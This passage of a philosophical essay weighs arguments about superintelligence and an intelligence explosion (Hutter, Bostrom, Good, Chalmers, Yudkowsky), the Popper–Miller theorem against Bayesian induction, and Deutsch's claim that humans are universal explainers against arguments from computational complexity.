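The formula has a maximum score, which is achieved by AIXI, an agent Hutter had already described. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in very simple environments but found it hard to say how well humans would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might already compare well with us.

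Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, supposed that intelligence has an upper limit, just as chess skill reaches its limit when a player never makes a mistake. Minds at the limit could then differ only in speed and in the information available to them. If humans were not far below it, they could understand a society of fast machines by recording it and playing the recording in slow motion. This is very close to Deutsch's picture, but Hutter thought it unlikely that humans are so near the limit.

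It is easy to argue that humans fall well short of AIXI. People forget evidence, make mistakes in arithmetic and consider only a handful of hypotheses at a time. Perfect coherence would require them to revise every credence correctly at every moment, which Rathmanner and Hutter call unrealistic for humans. But machines can't attain AIXI either, so this shortfall does not show how much of the gap a physical machine could close. The argument also needs the premise that human processing is unlikely to be close to the limits of what is physically possible, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states in *The Singularity*. Supporters can point out that a data centre, unlike the brain, does not have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts.

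Deutsch could grant all this and still object that the formula measures the wrong thing. It scores an agent on how well it achieves its goals, whether or not the agent can explain anything. Rathmanner and Hutter write that only a model's predictions matter for making decisions, not the model itself. An agent might therefore score far above any human without refuting Deutsch's claim that humans can understand whatever it understands. Even if that claim is true, people could still lose to such an agent at nearly everything they tried to do.

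### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to behave as the original would. In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes, he says that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That is about right, since four hours at that speed amount to four and a half years of thought. At a million times the speed of a brain, an emulation could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind, so it might prefer to spend its time in a virtual one.

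Bostrom's example of the collective form is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. He estimates that if one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. Such a collective is best at work that its members can divide among themselves, and it can improve by adding members or organising them better.

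Bostrom supports the quality form by pointing to other animals. Running an elephant's or a dolphin's brain faster would not enable it to follow a lecture. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other ways. If a small difference in the brain can remove one talent and leave the rest intact, there may be other talents that no human has ever had. Deutsch would reply that a program could supply whatever is missing, as it could for his imaginary person born unable to love.

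The three forms are harder to separate than they look. Hutter imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. If it uses the extra computing power to add inhabitants instead, each of them is only as intelligent as before. Hutter writes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but nobody knows how far this continues as a collective grows. He does think a mind can make better decisions if it speeds up while its surroundings do not, because it has longer to think about each observation. In that case, more speed looks much like more intelligence.

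### The intelligence explosion

In a 1965 paper, Good described how machine intelligence might reach these three forms. His ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it could therefore design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that human intelligence would soon be "left far behind", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought humanity's survival depended on building it soon, although he also wrote that people still had the advantage over machines in imagination.

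Good considered the explosion unquestionable, but his argument leaves a good deal to question. It shows that each machine could design a better one, without showing how much better. Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

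1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also has the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, stops the people or machines concerned from using their abilities.

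He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Deutsch agrees that people could build an AGI.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. If emulation did come first, emulated researchers running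 at high speed could help look for an extendible method.

To support the third premise, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10% is followed by one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Only the first sequence produces an explosion, although in both of them each machine designs a better one, as Good required.

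Chalmers also answers readers who doubt that "intelligence" is a single thing that machines could have more of. They can replace it with an ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming skill, provided that other abilities people care about increase with it. A machine that became much better at programming might also become better at science. It is less clear whether it would become wiser or happier, and Chalmers does not assume that it would.

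### Returns on reinvested thinking

A machine can invest its thinking in faster hardware or better algorithms, which allow it to do more thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the return on this investment is and whether it diminishes. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in 1942.

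When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. It grew this slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood it well enough to know this in advance. Nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate the corresponding number for a machine that improves itself, so Yudkowsky describes three possibilities.

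If k is below 1, the explosion dies out. Many problems require searching a vast number of possibilities, and each further step can take many times as much work as the last. Suppose that a machine's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work then produce a gain of about 14, and reinvesting the 14 adds roughly 0.00001 more. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.

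If k is slightly above 1, machines speed up the economy without a sudden break. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that machine minds could make the world economy double in between a month and a year. No single machine pulls ahead, because each contributes only a small part of the world's research.

Yudkowsky defends the third possibility, in which k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. People have invented farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could rewrite its own program or get hold of more computers without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. He also argues that intelligence was apparently not becoming drastically harder to improve as humans evolved, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*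 did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

The evidence is thin, as Yudkowsky partly admits when he calls his own summary of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if improvements came steadily up to the human level, they might become harder beyond it. The history of computer chess supports both sides. Giving a program many times more computing power lets it look only a few moves further ahead, which suggests that growth in intelligence would peter out, but chess programs have also improved much faster than the hardware they run on. Hutter believes in greater-than-human intelligence but finds an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, however good the software becomes. Yudkowsky's proposal for making progress is surprisingly Popperian. He wants each side to state its theory of returns precisely enough that the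 historical record could refute it.

### Where the case depends on Bayes

Solomonoff induction is entirely Bayesian, so anyone who rejects credences, or thinks that evidence never supports a theory, has to reject it as an account of rational belief. The Legg–Hutter measure is open to part of the same objection. A Popperian could accept its informal definition of intelligence, success at many goals in many environments, because that definition involves no credences. But the formula averages over environments with fixed weights, and the agent that maximises such an average must be a Bayesian with those weights as its priors. AIXI's top score on the measure therefore cannot count as independent evidence that Bayesians are right about reasoning.

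Little else in the case depends on Bayes. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence describe what a system can do, not how it does it. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as a kind of efficient search, the ability to hit narrow targets across many fields, but his question about returns would also apply to a machine that worked by conjecture and criticism. Good was a committed Bayesian, but his argument requires only that designing machines is a skill and that a better designer can produce an even better one.

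Chalmers's argument requires only the proportionality thesis and a mind-building method that people or machines can extend. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so he does not have to say whether a machine that behaves intelligently holds credences or even understands anything.

A Popperian therefore cannot defeat the argument for an intelligence explosion just by refuting induction. Since Deutsch accepts that people could build an AGI, he has to resist Chalmers's second or third premise. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so an AI+ must be better than the best human in some other way. Deutsch thinks the only other way is to know more, which humans can do too. Chalmers anticipates a similar objection, that humans may already be as intelligent as any system could be, and finds it implausible. A machine that reliably made better guesses than the best human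 scientists, and designed successors that made better ones still, would satisfy his premises even if people could understand every explanation once they saw it.

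## Whether evidence can make a theory more probable

Bayesians hold that a theory becomes more probable when one of its predictions comes true. Popper rejected this. He also argued that scientists should not seek probable theories, an argument that relies on only one rule of probability.

### Bold theories are improbable

For Popper, the content of a theory lies in what it rules out. "It will rain tomorrow morning" rules out a dry morning. "It will rain tomorrow morning and clear up by noon" also rules out a wet afternoon, so it says more, and there are more ways for it to be wrong. The general rule is

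P(A & B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Adding a claim B to a claim A can never raise the probability of the whole, because P(B | A) is at most 1. If the chance of rain in the morning is 0.6, and the chance that it then clears up is 0.5, the chance of both is 0.3. "It will either rain or not" has a probability of 1 but no content. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes Popper's conclusion that in science "we do not aim at high probability".

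Martin and his co-authors, statisticians and a mathematician, give an example from their work. The hypothesis that a treated group and an untreated group will do equally well on average is precise and easy to test. But it specifies one value in a continuous range, so a Bayesian calculation often gives it a probability of 0. The hypothesis that the two groups will differ by some amount then gets a probability of 1, though it gives a doctor almost no information.

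In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, who is a Bayesian, Deutsch uses an example from astronomy. An ellipse is a special case of an epicycle, so the theory that planets move on epicycles is more probable than Kepler's theory that they move on ellipses. Circles are less probable still, but Galileo preferred them because an ellipse raises the question of why it is stretched by just that amount. Deutsch says that Galileo was looking, if anything, for the "lowest possible probability that's still viable as a theory". Galileo was wrong about the circles, so preferring less probable theories does not guarantee success either.

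A Bayesian can accept all of this. A credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, not how useful it would be if true. Suppose an engineer planning a sea wall has a credence of 0.95 that the sea will rise and 0.5 that it will rise by between 40 and 60 centimetres. Only the second statement helps her decide how high to build, but she would still want to know whether her credence in it should be 0.5 or 0.05.

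Popper held that every universal law has a prior probability of exactly 0, so no evidence could raise it, according to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020). A law about an infinite universe makes infinitely many claims. If each claim has an independent probability of 0.99, the probability that a thousand are all true is about 0.00004, and it shrinks towards 0 as the number of claims grows. *Problems with Popper* (2012) calls Popper's understanding of elementary probability "inadequate and flawed".

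The weak step is the assumption of independence. Treating the colours of swans as independent already assumes that a thousand white swans are no guide to the colour of the next one. *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, by Norton, describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap met this problem when he tried to construct a logic of induction. Carnap first gave every complete description of the world the same probability. Learning that two objects had some property then left the probability that a third had it unchanged. When he changed the weights to favour worlds in which objects resemble one another, learning about some objects could change the probabilities for others. Norton concludes that Carnap's choice of weights made the induction work, not the rules of probability, which is awkward for Bayesians too.

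### The Popper–Miller theorem

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller published *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* in *Nature*. The two-page proof does not depend on any particular choice of priors. They wrote that Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years.

They took the Bayesian definition of the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h, which is the change in the probability of h:

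s(h | e) = P(h | e) − P(h)

Then they split h into two statements that are together equivalent to it:

h = (h or e) and (h or not-e)

The statement "h or e" follows from the evidence e, so learning e raises the statement's probability to 1, a gain of 1 − P(h or e).

The statement "h or not-e" amounts to "if e, then h". Once e is known, "not-e" is out of the question, so the probability of "h or not-e" becomes P(h | e). Before the evidence, the statement could be false only if e was true and h was false, so its probability was 1 − P(e) × (1 − P(h | e)). Subtracting the old probability from the new one gives

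s(h or not-e | e) = −(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e))

Both brackets are positive unless e was already certain or e proves h. Otherwise, e lowers the probability of "h or not-e", whatever the hypothesis, the evidence and the priors. This loss and the gain in the probability of "h or e" add up to s(h | e).

For example, a coin is either two-headed or fair. The hypothesis h is that it is two-headed, with a prior probability of 0.1, and the evidence e is that one flip lands heads.

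| Statement | Before the flip | After heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed (h) | 0.100 | 0.182 | +0.082 |
| Two-headed or heads (h or e) | 0.550 | 1.000 | +0.450 |
| Two-headed or tails (h or not-e) | 0.550 | 0.182 | −0.368 |

Popper and Miller attributed the gain of 0.450 in the table to deduction, because the flip guarantees that "two-headed or heads" is true. They described "two-headed or tails", which lost 0.368, as all of h that goes beyond e. They argued that inductive evidence would have to support the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, but that evidence always lowers that part's probability. They called the result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

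### Why most philosophers rejected the conclusion

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is over whether "h or not-e" really contains everything in h that goes beyond e.

Suppose somebody is about to flip the same coin again. If the coin is two-headed, the next flip will show heads, so this prediction is a consequence of h. It also goes beyond the evidence, because one head does not guarantee another. Before the first flip its probability was 0.55. After one head it is

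0.182 × 1 + 0.818 × 0.5 = 0.591.

The evidence has made a prediction about an unobserved flip more probable, which is what most people mean by inductive support. The prediction follows from "h or e" and "h or not-e" together but from neither alone, so Popper and Miller's split leaves it out of both parts. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* gives this kind of case as the main reason philosophers have almost uniformly rejected Popper and Miller's description of the second part.

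In 1987, Popper and Miller accepted the facts of such examples but replied that a statement gains probability only if it shares some logical consequence with the evidence. Here, "this flip shows heads" and "the next flip shows heads" both imply "at least one of the two flips shows heads", and they held that the gain depends on this shared consequence. They also challenged their critics to give a better account of what goes beyond the evidence.

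But the overlap remains when everyone knows that the coin is fair, and then one head does not make another any more likely. The logical relations are the same in both cases and only the credences differ, so logic alone cannot be the source of the support. *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (Eells, 1988) makes a similar point with two numerical examples. In one, the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6. In the other, it lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.6. The probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2 both times, while that of "h or e" rises by 0.3 in the first example and only 0.1 in the second. Deduction explains why the probability of "h or e" ends at 1, but not how far it had to rise to get there.

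Other critics asked why anyone should split a hypothesis in this way. Giordano (2022), in *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox*, reports several of their replies. In 1984 Isaac Levi pointed out that the gains and losses also add up correctly in other splits, but the second part receives a different amount of support. For example, "the coin is two-headed" is equivalent to "at least one of the first two flips shows heads" together with "the coin is two-headed or both flips show tails". The first statement follows from e, as before, but the probability of the second falls by only 0.143 instead of 0.368. Richard Jeffrey, also in 1984, defended splits in which the support for the parts does not add up to the support for the whole. Michael Redhead in 1985 and Andrew Elby in 1994 argued that some alternatives are at least as reasonable, and Giordano finds their arguments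 convincing.

Popper and Miller chose "h or e" because it is the strongest consequence of h that follows from e. In 1987 they added that inductive support should stay the same if one replaces h with any statement that is equivalent to it once e is known. "Two-headed or tails" is such a statement, and after a head it is as probable as "two-headed". But its probability was high before the flip only because the coin might have landed tails. The size of the drop after a head therefore reflects the prior chance of tails as much as any bearing the evidence has on two-headed coins.

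Lee Kelly, a Popperian blogger, draws a different lesson from the theorem. In *Critical Rationalism vs. Inductive and Subjective Interpretations of Probability* (2011), he argues that probability does not behave like confidence. He thinks that someone who becomes more confident in a theory becomes more confident in all its consequences. Yet if e lowers the probability of "h or not-e", which is a consequence of h, then e must raise the probability of that statement's denial, which contradicts h. Someone whose confidence followed these probabilities would become more confident in two statements that cannot both be true.

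The coin shows that there is nothing wrong with this. The denial of "two-headed or tails" is "the coin is fair and the flip showed heads". Seeing heads raises the probability of that from 0.45 to 0.82, and of a two-headed coin from 0.1 to 0.18. Both probabilities rise because the flip has ruled out a third possibility, a fair coin showing tails. Similarly, a detective who clears one of three suspects becomes more suspicious of both the others without contradicting himself.

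Giordano traces Popper and Miller's theorem to an oddity that logicians already knew: evidence can support a statement while counting against something the statement implies. If the support for a hypothesis h is the sum of the support for its two parts, and the part that follows from the evidence gains more support than h does, then by simple subtraction the other part must lose support. This holds for any such measure of support, whether or not it uses probabilities. Giordano accepts that the oddity is a fair criticism of measuring support by the change in probability, but thinks that Popper and Miller's version obscures the issue.

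### Deutsch's use of the theorem

Deutsch thinks that philosophers dismissed the theorem too quickly. He and Matjaž Leonardis have been working on a paper about it for years, because they find the original proof correct but too condensed for most readers. Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem and thinks it helps people avoid mistakes. In Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, he gives the example of a man who learns that his milkman was born in the same small village as he was. If the man handles the probabilities carelessly, he may conclude that the milkman is stalking him. But Deutsch objects to the idea that knowledge grows when people raise their credence in true theories.

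Deutsch explained the theorem to Carroll with an example borrowed from a well-known psychology experiment about a woman called Linda. Suppose that among women like Linda, one in ten is a banker, half are feminists, and one in fifty is both. If we then learn that Linda is a banker, the probability that she is both rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Being both implies being a feminist, but the probability that she is a feminist falls from 0.5 to 0.2. So evidence that supports a theory does not necessarily support its consequences. Deutsch infers that the interesting consequences of a theory gain credence only if they nearly restate the evidence.

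Carroll was not convinced. He said the evidence also raised the probability that Linda is a banker and not a feminist, so nobody would conclude from it that she is more likely to be a feminist. Deutsch answered that the credence in her being a feminist and the credence in her not being one had both risen. That must have been a slip, since the two always add up to 1, and he had correctly said earlier that her job counted against her being a feminist.

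Carroll's point is good, because a Bayesian calculates the probability of each consequence separately and never assumes that support passes from a theory to everything it implies. The coin example also counts against Deutsch's stronger inference. "The next flip will show heads" does not restate the result of the first flip, yet its probability rises when the first flip shows heads and is above 0.99 after ten heads in a row. Deutsch could reply, as Popper and Miller did, that the two statements overlap logically, but they overlap in the same way for a fair coin, where the first result does not change the probability of the next.

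### The problem of priors

A better argument of Popper's is that when two theories both imply the evidence, the evidence cannot change the ratio of their probabilities, because Bayes' theorem multiplies both by the same amount. Popper called this result "shattering". *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from it that evidence can never favour a general law over an absurd rival.

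Martin and colleagues adapt one of Popper's examples. They compare the theory that all swans are white with the theory that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are all white. If observers work only in Raleigh, no number of white swans will help them choose between the two.

They could go somewhere else and look, but whatever they find, somebody can invent a new theory that fits everything seen so far and differs only about the next case. A Bayesian who prefers "all swans are white" to these inventions has to get the preference from the priors, and so needs a reason for the priors. Solomonoff's reason is that an arbitrary exception takes a longer program to describe. Popper's side has a similar difficulty, because both theories have survived the same tests. Deutsch would say that the exception for Raleigh is easy to vary and explains nothing. Both sides therefore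 rely on a judgement about theories that doesn't come from observing swans.

Popper's other example was the choice between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's. He thought the evidence available in 1917 was equally compatible with both. It is a poor example, because Einstein had shown in 1915 that his theory accounted for the motion of Mercury and Newton's did not. Mercury creates a different problem for Bayesians, which Norton credits to the philosopher Clark Glymour. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's motion didn't match Newton's theory, so Einstein's credence in the discrepancy was already 1. Updating on something already certain changes nothing, yet everyone agrees that Mercury's motion strongly supported the new theory. Bayesians can try to work out what Einstein's credences would have been if he had not known about the discrepancy, but Glymour doubted that anyone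 could.

Norton rejects Popper's view that science can do without induction, but he does not think that the rules of probability explain how induction works. He distinguishes two problems with priors. First, they cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about three rival theories might give each a credence of one third, but this makes her twice as confident that one of the first two is true as that the third is. If a fourth theory turns up, her credences change although she has learned nothing about the world. Second, no prior is neutral. Evidence eliminates some possibilities and rescales the rest, so the remaining possibilities keep their original proportions.

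Bayesians reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one person starts with a credence of 0.1 that the coin is two-headed rather than fair, and another starts with 0.001. After twenty heads, both credences are above 0.999. They converge because the two hypotheses give each head a different probability. This doesn't happen with the swans in Raleigh, because both theories predict the same observations.

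Norton is also unpersuaded by the standard arguments for having credences at all. He writes that the Dutch book argument changes the subject. It replaces the original question, whether, say, the motion of the galaxies is good evidence that the universe will run down in billions of years, with a question about someone's beliefs and then with one about how that person should bet. Norton thinks the conditions assumed by Cox's theorem seem compulsory only to people who already think of belief as probability.

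Norton himself holds that there is no universal logic of induction and that the facts of a subject justify the inferences we make about it. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the decay of a radioactive atom, so probabilistic reasoning about atoms is sound. The fact that one coin in ten in the bag has two heads justifies probabilistic reasoning in the same way. Some physical theories allow several futures and attach no probabilities to them, and anyone who adds probabilities is pretending to know more than the theory contains. Norton (2021), in *Material Induction*, calls probabilistic methods "wonders" where they apply and says that Bayesians go wrong by treating them as a "universal default".

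Martin and colleagues try to assess hypotheses numerically without using priors. Their method gives each hypothesis a "possibility" between 0 and 1, which depends on how surprising the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. After one head, a two-headed coin has a possibility of 1 and a fair coin 0.5. After ten heads, the fair coin's possibility is about 0.001, which a Popperian might call a refutation. The method guarantees that a true hypothesis will receive a possibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. It also avoids the Popper–Miller result, because "h or not-e" can gain support. However, the calculation ignores relevant information about the bag the coin came from.

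### Testing without credence

Deutsch wants to do without numbers altogether. One of his reasons is that our best theories are false. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is 0. But Deutsch points out in *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science* that the two together contain much of our deepest knowledge of physics, while their denials are probably true and contain hardly any of it. Similarly, "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" explains something, but its denial explains nothing. If a theory T has an amount q of whatever scientists are trying to maximise, its denial has none. If q were a probability, the denial would have 1 − q.

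This argument is strong against the idea that science tries to maximise probability, but weaker against credences as such. A Bayesian can consistently give high credence both to the statement that quantum theory is approximately correct in certain circumstances and to the same statement about relativity. Deutsch agrees that both theories are extremely good approximations, but he would object that a list of circumstances in which the equations work does not explain anything.

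Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, offers the alternative view that a scientific theory is a conjectured explanation. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. An experiment provides something new to explain. A theory that cannot explain the result has a problem, but the result refutes it only if a good rival can explain the same things. In 2011, for example, physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, contrary to relativity. Relativity survived because nobody found a good explanation involving new laws of physics, and a badly attached optical cable turned out to explain the result.

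On Deutsch's account, a successful prediction does not support a theory, but it can create a problem for rival theories. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. The hypothesis that the coin is fair permits this result but does not explain the regularity. "Coincidence" is a bad explanation because it could account for any result. The hypothesis that the coin has two heads does explain the regularity, so the fair-coin hypothesis is tentatively refuted, even though it never made a false prediction. Deutsch gives no rule for how many heads this takes. People who disagree can keep flipping or, better, devise a crucial test, such as turning the coin over, in which every possible result would leave only one hypothesis unrefuted.

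He gives the same account of juries. When jurors find someone guilty beyond reasonable doubt, they have considered every explanation they can think of that would clear the defendant and found each one bad, rather than calculated a probability.

Carroll pressed Deutsch on cases where more than one good explanation survives. Dark matter, for example, might consist of heavy particles that rarely interact with anything, or of much lighter ones called axions. Physicists have to decide which experiments to pay for and whom to hire, and Carroll could not see how they could do this without credences. Deutsch replied that they should judge the prospects for increasing knowledge. He added that the best outcome of an experiment is one nobody foresaw, so nobody can give it a probability. He is right about unforeseen outcomes, but judging that one experiment has better prospects than another looks very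 like judging what is likely to happen, and Deutsch has not explained how to do it without some notion of likelihood. His method works best when a test can settle the question and helps least when people have to act before then.

Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that Bayesians can adopt everything useful in Popper's method. They already treat refutation as the extreme case of their own rule, and they can also adopt Deutsch's requirements for good explanations. Bayesian theories then add to Popper's method, so they should be able to solve any problem that it solves. Bradley also finds Deutsch's definitions circular. A result is not expected under a theory if it would cause a problem for the theory, and it causes a problem if the theory seems not to account for it, but Deutsch does not define "account for".

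The complaint about circularity has some force, especially in quantum theory. In the version Deutsch defends, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, so it is hard to say which results the theory leaves unexplained. Deutsch admits he has no exact definition and thinks none is possible, because scientists keep inventing new kinds of explanation. The claim that Bayesians have merely added to Popper is less persuasive, because a Popperian thinks the additions are false, and by the conjunction rule a theory that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong.

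### What the theorem proves

Popper and Miller proved that whenever evidence does not settle a hypothesis, at least one consequence of the hypothesis loses probability. This refutes the view that support for a theory spreads evenly over everything the theory implies. The result is compatible with Bayesianism, which requires only that evidence can raise the probability of some things it does not entail. The second flip of the coin is an example, since the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.59 however the hypothesis is split.

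The rise depends on two things that Bayes' theorem does not supply, the prior of 0.1 and the assumption that the coin stays the same from one flip to the next. Hume would have asked what justifies the assumption about the coin, and the failure of Popper and Miller's argument does not give Bayesians an answer. Popper's point about content does not depend on the theorem. Even if evidence can make theories more probable, a scientist who wanted only probable theories would never propose one worth testing.

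## Whether being universal makes all minds equal in reach

Deutsch claims that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation. The claim depends on how this ability relates to that of a universal computer, which can run any program. It does not depend on who is right about probability, so a Bayesian could accept it and a Popperian could deny it. Critics doubt that being able to run any program makes a mind a universal explainer, or that either ability makes minds equal when time and memory are limited.

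### Running a program without understanding it

Suppose a clerk follows written instructions to take two numbers, replace the larger with the difference between them, and repeat this until the two numbers are equal. Starting with 18 and 12, she gets 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, and writes down 6. She has found the side length of the largest square tiles that will exactly cover a floor 18 feet by 12. She could do thousands of these calculations without suspecting that they had anything to do with tiles.

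Searle's well-known argument uses a similar case. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules for answering questions written in it. The people outside receive sensible answers, but the person inside understands none of them. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) reports a common reply that Searle's example leads us to picture a very simple program, such as a table that lists a response to every possible conversation. That table would not fit inside the observable universe. A program small enough to run would need to represent concepts and reason about them, so it might understand Chinese even though the person running it did not.

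Aaronson takes no position on whether this is right. If it is, it strengthens the case against Deutsch, because a human with enough paper could work through the program of an alien's mind, and the alien's thoughts would occur without the human understanding any of them.

Deutsch's defenders answer that he never equated running a program with understanding it. That is true of Deutsch, but not of all his admirers. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* says that people's universality "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis", which is a thesis about what machines can compute. Deutsch's own remarks about apes show why this inference fails. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human intellect, so on his view the ape's hardware is already universal, yet apes explain nothing. The difference between apes and people therefore lies entirely in the program, and universal hardware does not guarantee that the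 human program can explain everything.

Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument for the second kind of universality. His best one is that conjecture and criticism are not specific to any subject. If so, people can start on any problem they can state. But they can solve it only if their minds can form the right guess, and the generality of the method does not guarantee that they can.

Critics can also set too high a standard for understanding. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, people understand part of the world if they have a connected set of true ideas about it. In the second, they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. An astronomer could perfectly grasp Ptolemy's theory, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, and still be wrong about the solar system. Physicists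 can have the first kind of understanding without the second, as they do of curved spacetime, which nobody can picture, while the clerk doing subtractions has neither kind.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit what people can do. Computational complexity theory, Aaronson's field, shows how large a concession this is. It studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, n.

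Suppose a host is planning a party. To find out which of n people dislike each other, he can compare each person with every person, which takes about n² steps. If he wants to consider every possible guest list, he has to look at 2ⁿ of them, because each person can be either on the list or off it. At a billion steps a second, the two tasks take very different times:

| People (n) | Comparing everyone (n² steps) | Considering every list (2ⁿ steps) |
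|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 millionths of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |

For 100 people, the first task takes 10,000 steps and the second about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the second would take 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years, and adding 20 people to the list would bring the time back to 40 trillion. Aaronson writes that such gaps are so vast that "one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible one.

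However, this counts against the case for superintelligence as well as against Deutsch. A mind that differed from ours only in being a million times faster would gain almost nothing on the second task. To do much better than us, it would need a better method, and a method is knowledge that one mind can teach another.

Aaronson gives an example that fits Deutsch's argument well. It is impossible to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. The standard puzzle-solving programs of 2011 would try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps would grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time for this problem. A person sees at once that there is one pigeon too many, and this one-sentence explanation works for any number of pigeons with one fewer hole. If explanations generally let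 people skip the search like this, a small memory and a short life may matter less than the table suggests.

But nobody has shown that every truth has a short explanation, and finding an explanation may be far harder than following one. Checking that 43 × 37 = 1,591 is quicker than finding the factors of 1,591. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the difference is so large that much of the internet's security has relied on it. In mathematics, a computer can find any proof of up to 1,000 symbols by trying every string up to that length, but this would take far longer than the universe will remain habitable. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether a much faster method might exist, and noted that it could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Aaronson writes that if a fast method worked for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, it would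 be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Complexity theorists generally assume that no such method exists.

Deutsch's definition of a universal explainer covers both creating and understanding explanations. Two minds might each be able to understand anything the other taught, even if one could discover in a week what would take the other more than a lifetime.

Aaronson's discussion of prime numbers is the closest parallel to Deutsch's claim. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. There is certainly a next prime, and it is easy to write a program that would eventually find it. But no mathematician would have said that the next prime was already known. Aaronson suggests that knowing something means having a method that produces the answer in a reasonable time. By that standard, the ability to explain everything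 eventually falls far short of the ability to explain it in a reasonable time.

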